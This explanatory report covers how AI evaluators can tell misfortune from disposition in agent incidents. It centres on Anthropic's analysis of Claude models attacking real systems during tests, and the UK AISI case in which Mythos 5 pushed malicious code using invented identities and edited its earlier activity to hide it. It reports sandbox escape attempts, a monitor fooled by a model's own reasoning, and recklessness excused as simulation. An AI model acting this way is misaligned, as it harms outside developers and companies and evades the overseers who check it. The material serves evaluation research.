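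Even then, Anthropic did not fully excuse the models. It noted that Opus 4.7 had carried on after recognising that its target was real, and that Mythos 5 was wrong to go to such lengths to publish its package, whatever it believed. By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming both poor operational security and the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The September assessment gave the models' faults their current names, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on) and *recklessness* (pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm).

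Anthropic's July verdict depended on what the models believed, which it had inferred from their written reasoning. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so it seemed to have made an honest mistake. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that evidence, and that it had been in a hurry to disclose the incidents.

One of Anthropic's automated monitors had the same weakness. When run on the Mythos 5 record, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

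A false belief excuses an agent's actions only if the agent formed it reasonably. In September, Anthropic therefore tested how the models had formed their beliefs and how much their actions depended on those beliefs. It mainly used resampling, which means restarting a model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the record, to see how often it acts the same way.

### What Mythos 5 could have known

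Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the run on its own and asked whether it came from a real system or a simulated one. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1% of its actions. For 72% of its actions it described the outputs as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it didn't address the question.

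These figures overstate the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the 1% counts only remarks that the model made unprompted. The copies also hadn't read the false assurance that there was no internet access. That assurance gives an agent that trusts its operator some reason to think a real-looking website is a good imitation.

That reason should have weakened as evidence of the real internet accumulated, but the model became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect real systems. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model about this possibility. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged it. The share was about 15% by action 250 and near zero when the package was published. It jumped to about 40% after the harness summarised the record for the second time. The timing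 suggests that the accumulated text was helping to sustain the model's belief, although the share had fallen after an earlier summary.

The model had considered early on whether the internet it was using was real. At action 81 it noted that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those of the real internet. At the next action it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be unacceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It never tested this systematically.

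The share of the model's answers admitting possible harm also rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described its question as a private note that operators would not read. When the model admitted possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it then said it was certain that nothing was real, and in only 7% it stopped or scaled back its plan.

Anthropic also looked for signs of unstated doubt in the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns this activity into written descriptions. Of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, 44 came with a description indicating that its surroundings were real. The tool sometimes produces false descriptions, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence, and the behavioural results don't depend on it.

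### Signs, statements and reminders

If Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it sincerely thought they were fake, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67, when it was about to commit to the upload. At each point, the researchers changed a tool output or added one to include signs of a real or a fake system, such as security certificate details, and let the model continue for five turns.

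The signs changed what the model wrote but had little effect on what it did. In about 11% of unedited replays from action 67, and 88% of those with added signs of reality, it noted that the target might be real. Whichever signs it saw, it acted outside its sandbox, the closed area meant to contain the test, in about 45% of replays from action 67 and 74% to 89% of those from action 58. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real package index or a very complete simulation, and it continued anyway.

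Stating plainly that the machine was a live host on the public internet, not an imitation, worked much better. When Anthropic added a line saying this to the output, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

The result partly supports both readings. On the misfortune reading, a model that stops when it knows the truth is not malicious, and one accurate sentence would have prevented the attack. But the model held back only when it was nearly certain that it was not in a simulation, and people apply a stricter standard to dangerous acts. A demolition crew doesn't go ahead if it thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that someone is inside the building. Anthropic bases its charge of recklessness mainly on the model's need for near certainty, and the charge holds even if the model sincerely believed it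 was in a simulation.

Anthropic also tested whether a reminder of the rules would stop the model. At points near harmful actions, it inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model never stopped without the message. The table shows how often it stopped when the message was the last entry in the record, and when one or more of the model's own turns followed the message.

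| Model turns after the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. It resembles self-conditioning, except that the model was continuing a course of action rather than repeating an arithmetic error.

The 40% is evidence that a few turns of contrary behaviour greatly weaken a rule, not that models forget a rule within three turns. The turns after the reminder came from the original run, in which nobody had reminded the model of anything. In the last row of the table, the model was therefore reading a history in which it seemed to have ignored an instruction three times. In a live run, it would probably have stopped when it first read the reminder. The weakening is a problem in a long run if the agent starts breaking its original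 instructions and nobody intervenes.

### A stop that rarely happened again

The research model's decision to stop had been one of the more hopeful parts of the July account. Anthropic replayed the run from that decision, letting the model take up to ten more actions. The model stopped in 5.5% of the replays, so good conduct in a single run can be luck, as bad conduct can.

Despite the low figure, the model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. But a model that carries on once may be more likely to carry on again, because its record now contains that choice. In that case it could have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

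The model did respond to evidence. It never stood down when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one or otherwise made the company look fake, and it always stood down when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. But that conclusion had to appear in the model's own reasoning, and the model was not good at reaching it. In replays of the period when it was testing the internet, it decided 75% of the time that it was in a simulation. It had read 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to a real system, while a fresh copy that saw the same items separately read 66% that way.

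Anthropic then changed the instructions to say that if a failure in the environment had made the task impossible, the model could end the run without penalty by using a command and giving a valid explanation. When replays started from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it always took this option within four turns. When they started from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it did so within ten turns in 40% of replays.

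This is some of the best evidence for the misfortune reading. The model looked for other targets after a timer had shut down the right one, and it would have quit if it could. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it. The hand-off tool that cut unsafe requests by Gemini 3.5 Flash gave that model a similar way to quit, though it was far less effective once the model had spent more than a hundred actions looking for a way to continue.

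In another replay, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. The model interpreted the evidence correctly and attacked none of the systems involved, but it always went on to look for other targets that might be simulated. A model that keeps searching for such targets will eventually mistake a real machine for a simulated one.

### Opus 4.7 and permission

When questioned during the attack, Opus 4.7 described its target as a real company rather than a simulation 89% of the time, and claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time. The reason given was usually that it could reach the company from the exercise network and the name matched. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live systems, the model always conceded that it did not cover them.

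That concession is weak evidence by itself, because a pointed question makes it more likely. Anthropic found that the wording of its questions affected the answers. Replaying the run with an edited record is more informative. The table shows what the model did to the real company's system in replays with different additions to the record.

| Addition to the record | Only read pages or data | Altered data, scanned, or tried to get past a login |
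|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Registration record of a long-established business | 50% | 17% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 21% | 2% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

More proof that the company was real made no difference, as one would expect if the model had already identified it as real. A sign that the model lacked permission stopped nearly all of the serious actions, and an explicit prohibition stopped everything. Anthropic could have put such a prohibition in the prompt, so its absence explains a good part of the failure. But a careful person deleting a stranger's account would have asked whose system it was or whether they had permission, and the model's reasoning raised either question in only 1.5% of replays.

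The early version of Opus 4.6 was similar. It never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated the outsiders' machines as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and did not ask in any of them whether it had permission to attack those machines. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely, and is less worried about it because the model tried so often to stop.

### Other models in the same position

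To find out how much the particular model mattered, Anthropic restarted other Claude models just before the harmful turns. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays. Claude Opus 5, a newer model, held back in all of them, and Claude Mythos 5.1 in about 85%. (The 23% implies that Mythos 5 went ahead 77% of the time, compared with 45% in the earlier test at the same point. The two tests measured different things over different numbers of turns, so the models are best compared within one test.)

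The other results were more mixed. When the research model was about to attack its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Mythos 5.1 did consistently well, but no model was simply safe or unsafe across all the histories.

Anthropic acknowledges that a restarted model in these replays inherits a long history of decisions it did not make, and that some of its bad behaviour may come from continuing that history. The restarted model also took only one turn. For a fairer test, Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and let each model start from the beginning. A language model acting as auditor created the environment and adjusted it during the run.

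One scenario was a broken capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code or breaking into an outsider's system. Out of 150 runs, 82% included such an action for Mythos 5, 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. A second scenario used ordinary software and data work that the model could not finish without pushing at the limits of its sandbox.

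| Model | Severely harmful action in the security task | Attempted escape in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 is far worse than the other models on the security task, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any model would have done the same. Sonnet 4.6 had a higher escape rate than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst on escapes. On the security task, two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, had lower rates than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, so the results don't support July's tentative suggestion that more advanced models respond better. This may be partly because older models are less able to carry out such attacks.

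The second column also gives some reason to doubt Anthropic's view that the behaviour in the incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use. Trying to get out of a sandbox is less serious than attacking a company, but half of the models in the table tried to do it in roughly half or more of their runs, with no instruction to hack anything.

Anthropic gives several reasons to be cautious about the absolute rates. The auditor tries to bring out bad behaviour, so a fixed environment would probably produce less of it. Other language models graded the runs, and people could check only some of their verdicts. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage. It also doesn't know how often real users create the conditions that the auditor set up.

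In every run in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, its reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of these runs it took everything to be simulated, and in the other 24% it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. The situation in these runs was in fact simulated, and a model that correctly works this out harms nobody by attacking simulated people, so 82% is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack real people. But in the original run, the same model reached the same conclusion when it was false.

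### What training contributed

Evidence from training also favours the disposition reading. Anthropic had made two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one on tasks designed to teach limits. In some, the task was impossible and the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure without trying to get round the obstacle. There were some signs that these tasks made the model lazy, and Bench2Robust had avoided rewarding agents for stopping because of the same worry. The other version, trained without these tasks, scored slightly worse on safety tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

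Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it further on a wider set of such tasks. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the midway model averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1 and the new version about 2.8. All three were tested in the same simulated situations, so the difference came from training.

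Environment faults may also have contributed earlier, during training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it by saying that the website or program was simulated. These cases were concentrated in tasks that involved operating websites and programs, some of which had a flaw that made the proper solution unavailable. The model tried to complete these tasks anyway, for instance by resetting other people's passwords or inventing data. Training on broken tasks could teach a model bad habits for dealing with them. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, which would not be expected if training were steadily rewarding it, and Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

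### What is left of the misfortune reading

Misfortune still explains how the incidents started. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended. To address the other faults, it now requires outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable, state what is in scope, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). An instruction still applies when the environment doesn't work as intended, whereas a description becomes false and misleads the model.

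The resampling results support these rules, since a working exit, a clear prohibition or a plain statement of fact each stopped a model that had originally gone on to do harm. The misfortune reading can't explain why the models differed so much when they faced the same record, or why Mythos 5 carried on after writing that its target might be real. That reading is strongest for the early version of Opus 4.6, whose attempts to stop failed through no fault of its own, and weakest for Mythos 5.

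The small number of incidents doesn't help settle the matter. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious, but few of those runs can have combined open internet access, a task with no easy solution and a model with its cyber safeguards off. Nobody can calculate a rate from the seven bad runs without knowing how many runs met all three conditions.

### METR and the British incident

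Nearly all of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, with access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks that the two can extend. No findings on the four incidents appear to have come out by early December 2026. METR staff published a separate, lighter review in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a risk report that Anthropic had written in August.

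A separate incident is a better outside check. In late July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running its own hacking tests, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine runs out of 43, or 21%. If those were all of its runs, the other six models together took unsanctioned actions in one run out of 79.

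In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. When challenged, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name, Scientific American reports. Anthropic had found no such concealment in its own four incidents.

The AISI incident is also harder to attribute to bad luck. The agent's internet access didn't result from a misconfiguration, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that in some runs the agent went straight to the harmful method even though it had instructions for solving the task as intended. AISI still accepted some of the blame. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's August report as saying that the institute's design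 choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet.

AISI then investigated the model's behaviour in simulated copies of the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found the same habit that Anthropic had described, of deciding on poor grounds that the people it was targeting were simulated. They also found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people, which is difficult to reconcile with an honest mistake about whether those people were simulated. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says in its reasoning that it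 is in a simulation.

Other companies' models gave similar but weaker results. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in a separate set of simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. The disposition is therefore not unique to Claude, and it is not always weaker in newer models.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether some newer models behaved better because of training or because they noticed they were being tested. Noticing a test could make a model's behaviour worse or better. Mythos 5 behaved worst when it thought nothing was real, but another model may behave better when it suspects a test. Its record in simulations would then be a poor guide to what it would do on a real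 network.

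## How evaluators can separate misfortune from disposition

Two rates determine how much harm a model does after mishaps: how often it meets them, and how often it does harm once it has. Evaluators can measure the two separately. If each run meets at most one mishap, then

rate of harm = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Pr(mishap *i*) × Pr(harm | mishap *i*)

where the sum covers every kind of mishap, such as a dead link or a refused permission. Luck and the state of the environment mostly affect the chance of meeting a mishap. The chance of harm afterwards reflects the model's disposition, at least under the harness it ran in.

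A single overall figure can favour the wrong model, as in this invented example.

| | Runs that meet a mishap | Harm after a mishap | Harm overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Model B | 5% | 60% | 3% |

If a company uses both models in a setting where half of all runs have a mishap, Model A will do harm in 5% of runs and Model B in 30%, even though Model B looks slightly safer.

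Pooling different kinds of mishap can also mislead. Suppose both models do harm after 60% of refused permissions and 4% of dead links. A meets dead links in 36% of its runs and refused permissions in 4%, while B meets refused permissions in 5% of its runs and no dead links. The table would look almost the same, even though the two models respond identically to each kind of mishap.

Some mishaps come from an agent's own habits rather than bad luck. For example, an agent that never deletes its temporary files will sometimes fill its disk. If one agent has more mishaps than another on the same tasks in the same environment, the difference is partly the first agent's own doing, and an evaluator who looks only at what happens after a mishap will miss this.

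Harm also varies in severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed a measure of risk from safety engineering:

safety = 1 − Pr(violation) × average severity of a violation

A violation counts as 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. The researchers keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster. But the score alone can also hide one, since an agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of runs scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a catastrophic, high-severity violation in 1%.

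### Repeating the whole run

Running the same agent on the same task many times shows whether one bad run was typical. It also gives the overall rate of harm, even if evaluators don't know the cause.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 research questions and 26 customer-service tasks. They scored consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, one that succeeds in four scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. Consistency was low for every model and improved little over two years of releases, even though accuracy rose.

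An agent that fails every time gets a consistency score of 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent performs well. With only five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random will average 0.2 instead of 0.

Variation between runs makes it hard to tell whether a repair worked. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures by teams of agents on web tasks and reran the tasks with the model's temperature at zero. A rerun reproduced the original failure only 68% of the time, and all three reruns reproduced it in 41% of cases. So if an engineer changes a prompt and the old failure disappears, there was about a one-in-three chance that it would have disappeared without the change. But even with three attempts, at most 6.9% of the failed tasks succeeded when rerun, so most of the reruns that avoided the original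 failure must have failed in some other way.

A series of clean runs can make evaluators too confident that a model is safe. If a model does harm with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. By that standard, 100 clean runs are still compatible with harm in up to about 3% of runs, and it takes about 3,000 clean runs to lower that limit to one in a thousand.

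When mishaps are rare, an evaluator can easily miss a model's tendency to do harm after them. Model B does harm after most mishaps, but an evaluator who gave it 20 ordinary runs would have a 54% chance of seeing no harm. One hundred ordinary runs would include only about five mishaps, and if B did no harm in any of them, the evaluator still couldn't rule out a rate of harm after mishaps as high as 45%.

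### Breaking the environment on purpose

Evaluators can cause mishaps deliberately instead of waiting for them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between model A's 4% rate and model B's 3% rate in ordinary runs, they would need about 5,300 runs of each model. If every run contains a mishap, the rates to compare are 10% and 60%, and fewer than 20 runs of each model are enough.

Each run with a fault needs a matching run without one. This comparison let Jha and colleagues show that their agents rarely did harm without a fault. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a dataset with the same design. For each input, the researchers recorded a run without a fault, then repeated it with the same model and an added fault. Their ten kinds of fault include failed and slow tools, corrupted outputs, endless loops, and requests that go to the wrong tool or agent.

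According to the paper, this pairing establishes that the environment was to blame and not the model. One clean run isn't quite enough to establish that. A model that makes a serious mistake in 20% of its runs will produce a clean run 80% of the time, and its mistake may happen to fall in the run with the fault. Several runs with the fault and several without it would show how much the fault raises the rate of serious mistakes.

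Rabanser and colleagues also injected faults, with a probability of 0.2, and divided each model's success rate with faults by its rate without them. Most models scored near the maximum. Surprisingly, rewording the instructions hurt performance more than technical failures did. Faults hurt performance far more in the Bench2Robust simulator, where they were more frequent and sometimes blocked every route to the goal. Like other scores based only on success, the ratio doesn't penalize an agent that gets past a fault by guessing someone's password.

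Evaluators who deliberately break the environment still need logs of real runs to learn how often it breaks in ordinary use. They can delete a file whenever they choose, but they can't easily make a model commit a mistake of its own at a chosen moment. To study mistakes, they need to start from runs in which the model has already made one.

### Changing one thing partway through

Luan and colleagues replayed each recorded run up to a chosen point and let the agents continue from there. The original failure recurred 81% of the time, compared with 68% for full reruns. Keeping the early part fixed removes some randomness and makes it easier to see the effect of changing the record or the environment.

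The evaluator first needs some idea of what to change. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to tell whether suspicious behaviour reflects misalignment, recommends starting with hypotheses about the cause, because a confused model can act the same way as one with bad intentions. A related forum post, *Why did my model do that?*, gives the example of a coding agent that puts a bug into the program that monitors it. The bug looks like sabotage but may be an ordinary mistake, and the two need different fixes.

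Each hypothesis should predict which change will alter the behaviour. If Nova Pro renamed its account in the Alex Turner run because it misunderstood the page, a clearer label should prevent the renaming, but if the model tends to use whatever powers it has, the label should make little difference. Anthropic's CHIVE system automates this kind of testing by editing prompts to check explanations of unexpected behaviour. Anthropic treats only the measured effect of the edits as evidence, even when the system's written explanation is convincing.

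*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes five changes an evaluator can make at a chosen step in a run. After each change, the evaluator lets the agent continue by itself from that step many times and compares how often the run ends badly.

| Change | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Draw the agent's action again | Whether the model usually makes that choice |
| Force a particular action | Whether a different choice would have prevented the harm |
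| Replace the environment's reply | Whether a fault or misleading output led to the harm |
| Edit the history | Whether something earlier in the record influenced the agent |
| Switch to another model | Whether the harm depends on the model |

Drawing an action again can make it hard to tell which action was to blame, because the agent must also choose all its later actions again. Suppose an agent greets a customer, decides whether to give a refund it shouldn't give, and then carries out its decision. It decides wrongly half the time, and nothing else affects the outcome. In the recorded run it decided wrongly. If an evaluator redraws the decision, half of the new runs end well. If the evaluator redraws the greeting instead, the agent also makes a new decision, so half of the new runs again end well, and the greeting seems as much to blame as the decision.

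Shah deals with this by looking for the *point of commitment*, the last step at which redrawing still makes a statistically clear difference. In the example, redrawing the final step changes nothing, so the point of commitment is the decision. One weakness of this rule is that the answer can change with the number of replays. If the agent has a 1% chance of cancelling the refund at the final step, enough replays will make that difference statistically clear and move the point of commitment there.

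Some failures also occur only if two steps both go wrong. Suppose each step goes wrong 30% of the time. In a run where both did, redrawing the first step also redraws the second, which lowers the chance of harm from 100% to 9%. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 30%. These reductions of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to more than the 100 points there were to explain.

Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. A step's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every order in which an evaluator could fix the steps at their recorded values. Here, each of the two steps gets 45.5 points, for the correct total of 91. In a simulated case like this one, Shah's software estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and about zero for a third that had no effect. The software has passed such tests only on simulated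 cases with known causes, and its demonstrations used imitation tools.

### Measuring the chance of success at each step

Evaluators can also account for randomness later in the run by estimating the probability of success just before and just after each step. That randomness affects both estimates, so any difference between them comes from the step. In the refund example, the probability of success is 50% both before and after the greeting, and drops to zero after the wrong decision.

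Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, applied this method to 47 failed software repairs by a Qwen3.6 model with 27 billion parameters. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and used the project's tests to see how often it succeeded. In 17 runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the decline in the chance of success. In the other 30, the decline was spread over several steps.

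The biggest drop in an agent's chance of success typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 81% of cases, the drop came at a step that only read something, such as opening a file, after which the agent settled on a wrong explanation of the bug. Reading a file can't count as a mistake under the definition used elsewhere, so the step that most reduces an agent's chances may not be the one an annotator marks as wrong.

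The method takes a lot of computation and is still imprecise. Each run required 331 continuations on average. In simulations by Shen and colleagues, the method found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. They are more confident about a *point of no return*, after which the chance of success is very likely below 15%.

The method also works only on some tasks. Of the 150 tasks in the study, 77 succeeded in all eight initial runs and 28 in none, and the researchers could not use either group to find where a promising run went wrong. They used the 21 tasks with two to six successes. The agent also had fewer steps left the later it restarted, so part of any drop in success at later restarts may come from running out of steps.

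The results are still useful. The researchers estimate that restarting runs from scratch once their measured chance of success fell far enough would raise success on these tasks from 44% to 57%. An evaluator concerned with harm could use the same procedure to measure the chance of an unsafe action instead.

### Checking that the copy matches the original

All of these experiments assume that a restored run is in the same state as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp reported in November 2026 how easily this assumption can fail. They used a benchmark in which simulated tools fail at random and saved 24 states partway through runs. They then continued from each state with a fixed script instead of a language model, so a model's randomness couldn't affect the results.

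The restored copies matched the saved states byte for byte, and five copies of the same state always behaved alike. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position of the random-number generator that decided which tool calls failed, so different calls failed in the copies than in the original run. Once the researchers restored that position too, the copies behaved like the original run in every state.

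Comparing copies with one another would have missed the problem, because they all had the same wrong luck. Comparing final scores would also have missed it, because the script retried each tool until it worked and always got the same result. A language model might respond differently to an extra failure, but this experiment didn't test that. Zero divergences in 24 states is also consistent with a true rate as high as about 14%.

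If a copy differs from the original run, an evaluator can still learn what an edit does by comparing edited and unedited versions of that copy, but the result may not explain the original incident. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how often an unedited copy matches the original and to publish that figure with their conclusions.

Evaluators may be unable to copy a run exactly when the model is on someone else's servers. The two researchers resent some requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched. When exact copies are impossible, evaluators have to run many continuations and compare rates. Shen and colleagues could rebuild only 74% of the runs they tried because the rest printed output that changed each time, so their results leave out the less predictable environments.

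Repeated replays from the same point add less information than the same number of independent runs. Anthropic noted that repeated answers from the same point in its own replays were highly correlated. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 replays from each of ten points, and results from the same point have a correlation of 0.2, the figure Pakhomov and Nijkamp assumed for repeated runs of a task when planning an experiment. The 1,000 replays then provide only about as much information as 48 independent runs. Adding ten new points would be more informative than running another thousand replays from the same ten.

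### Putting other models in the same position

If a second model takes over just before the harmful action and does something else, then the situation didn't force the harm. Anthropic used this test on its security incidents and found large differences between Claude models.

One limitation of the test is that a model taking over another model's run inherits a history it might never have produced. Suppose that model C goes ahead with an attack in half of the runs it takes over, and model D does so in a fifth. If C reaches the same position in 1% of its own runs and D in 50%, C will attack in 0.5% of its own runs and D in 10%. Evaluators should therefore also run each model from the beginning.

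The other limitation appears when every model does the same harmful thing. Perhaps no sound agent could have known better, or the models may share a flaw because they were trained on similar data with similar rewards. Adding more models won't settle which explanation is right. Somebody has to decide whether the action was reasonable given what the agent knew.

### Judging what the agent could have known

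Before judging an action, an evaluator should check that the agent took it. The content-filter failures that Wang and colleagues found, in which the harness made up the final answer, come from Who&When, a public collection used to test methods for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. The filter stopped 26 of the 58 runs (45%) by one hand-built team of agents, and 25 of those ended with an answer from the harness. The collection's labels attribute four of these 25 failures to the coordinating agent and 21 to another agent. A method that reproduces those labels will score well by attributing a software fault to agents.

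Wang and colleagues recommend reporting agents' errors separately from runs that the harness ended. The distinction matters for harm as well as failure, because a harness can prevent an agent from stopping or prompt it to continue after it has stopped.

In 95 failed runs studied in detail, 79% of the failures began with an agent making a wrong decision, inventing a fact or misreading information. Another 13% began with a defective task description, a faulty tool or an outside system, and the rest began with poor coordination between agents. The tasks ran in controlled environments, though, and an AI model classified the failures, so misfortune could account for a larger share in ordinary use.

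AI judges are not yet good at this work, though evaluators will want to use them because few people have time to read thousands of long runs. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to find the first mistake in runs from their TRAVERSE benchmark. The table shows how often each judge named the exact step in flawed runs, and how often it reported a mistake in flawed and clean software runs. The last column is approximate because it is calculated from other figures in the paper.

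| Judge | Exact step, software | Exact step, computer use | Flawed software runs flagged | Clean software runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 82% | 55% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 19% | 23% | 74% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 28% | 66% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 32% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 32% | 17% |

Judges often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in 49% of flawed software runs. Judges did much better on the shorter science runs, where GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time.

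Rahman and colleagues say that judges find it much easier to tell whether a run contains a mistake at all. The best F1 scores, which combine the share of flawed runs a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, were 70% for software and 88% for computer use. But a judge that flagged every run would have scored 68% and 86%, because flawed runs are common in the benchmark. The judges clearly showed an ability to detect mistakes only on the science runs, where the best score was 80% and flagging every run would have scored 54%.

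The problem persists with newer judges. In the study by Shen and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs. A person and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the same runs from pages showing only the task and the steps, and flagged at most one of the ten.

The same study compared judges' labels with the measured chance of success. For 66% of the steps that the four main judges marked as the first mistake, the agent was no more likely to fail after the step than before it. This counts against using the labels to decide when to restart an agent, but it doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, because a careless step can turn out to be harmless. Evaluators can look for drops in the chance of success to find what ruined a run, but to judge whether the model is careless, they should also count the careless steps that did no damage.

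An evaluator can avoid hindsight bias by hiding the outcome and everything else that came after the action, then asking whether a careful agent would have taken it. Several people should answer separately, and if an AI judge is used, people should also review a sample of its answers. For a serious incident, reading the record closely is still worthwhile.

### What a report should state

A useful report gives a separate rate for each kind of mishap and the number of runs behind it. For example, model B might be refused a permission in five of 100 ordinary runs. Evaluators might then refuse permission on purpose in 40 runs and find that the model tried to get round the refusal in 24 of them (60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 74%). If it did nothing comparable in 40 matching runs where permission was granted, its rate there is probably below 7.5%. Readers who know how often permissions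 are refused in their own company can then estimate the risk that the model will try to get round a refusal.

The report should describe the harness, the tools, the agent's permissions and instructions, and whether the agent had a working way to stop. It should count serious violations separately instead of averaging them with minor ones. It should also give one count for runs that the harness ended and another for runs that the evaluators couldn't reconstruct, because leaving them out can change the rates.

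Evaluators who claim that something in the history caused the behaviour should report what happened when they removed or replaced it, and how well a replay from an unedited copy matched the original run. They should give both the number of different situations and the number of replays. If they call an action reckless, they should list what the agent had seen by then, who judged the action, and how often the judges agreed.

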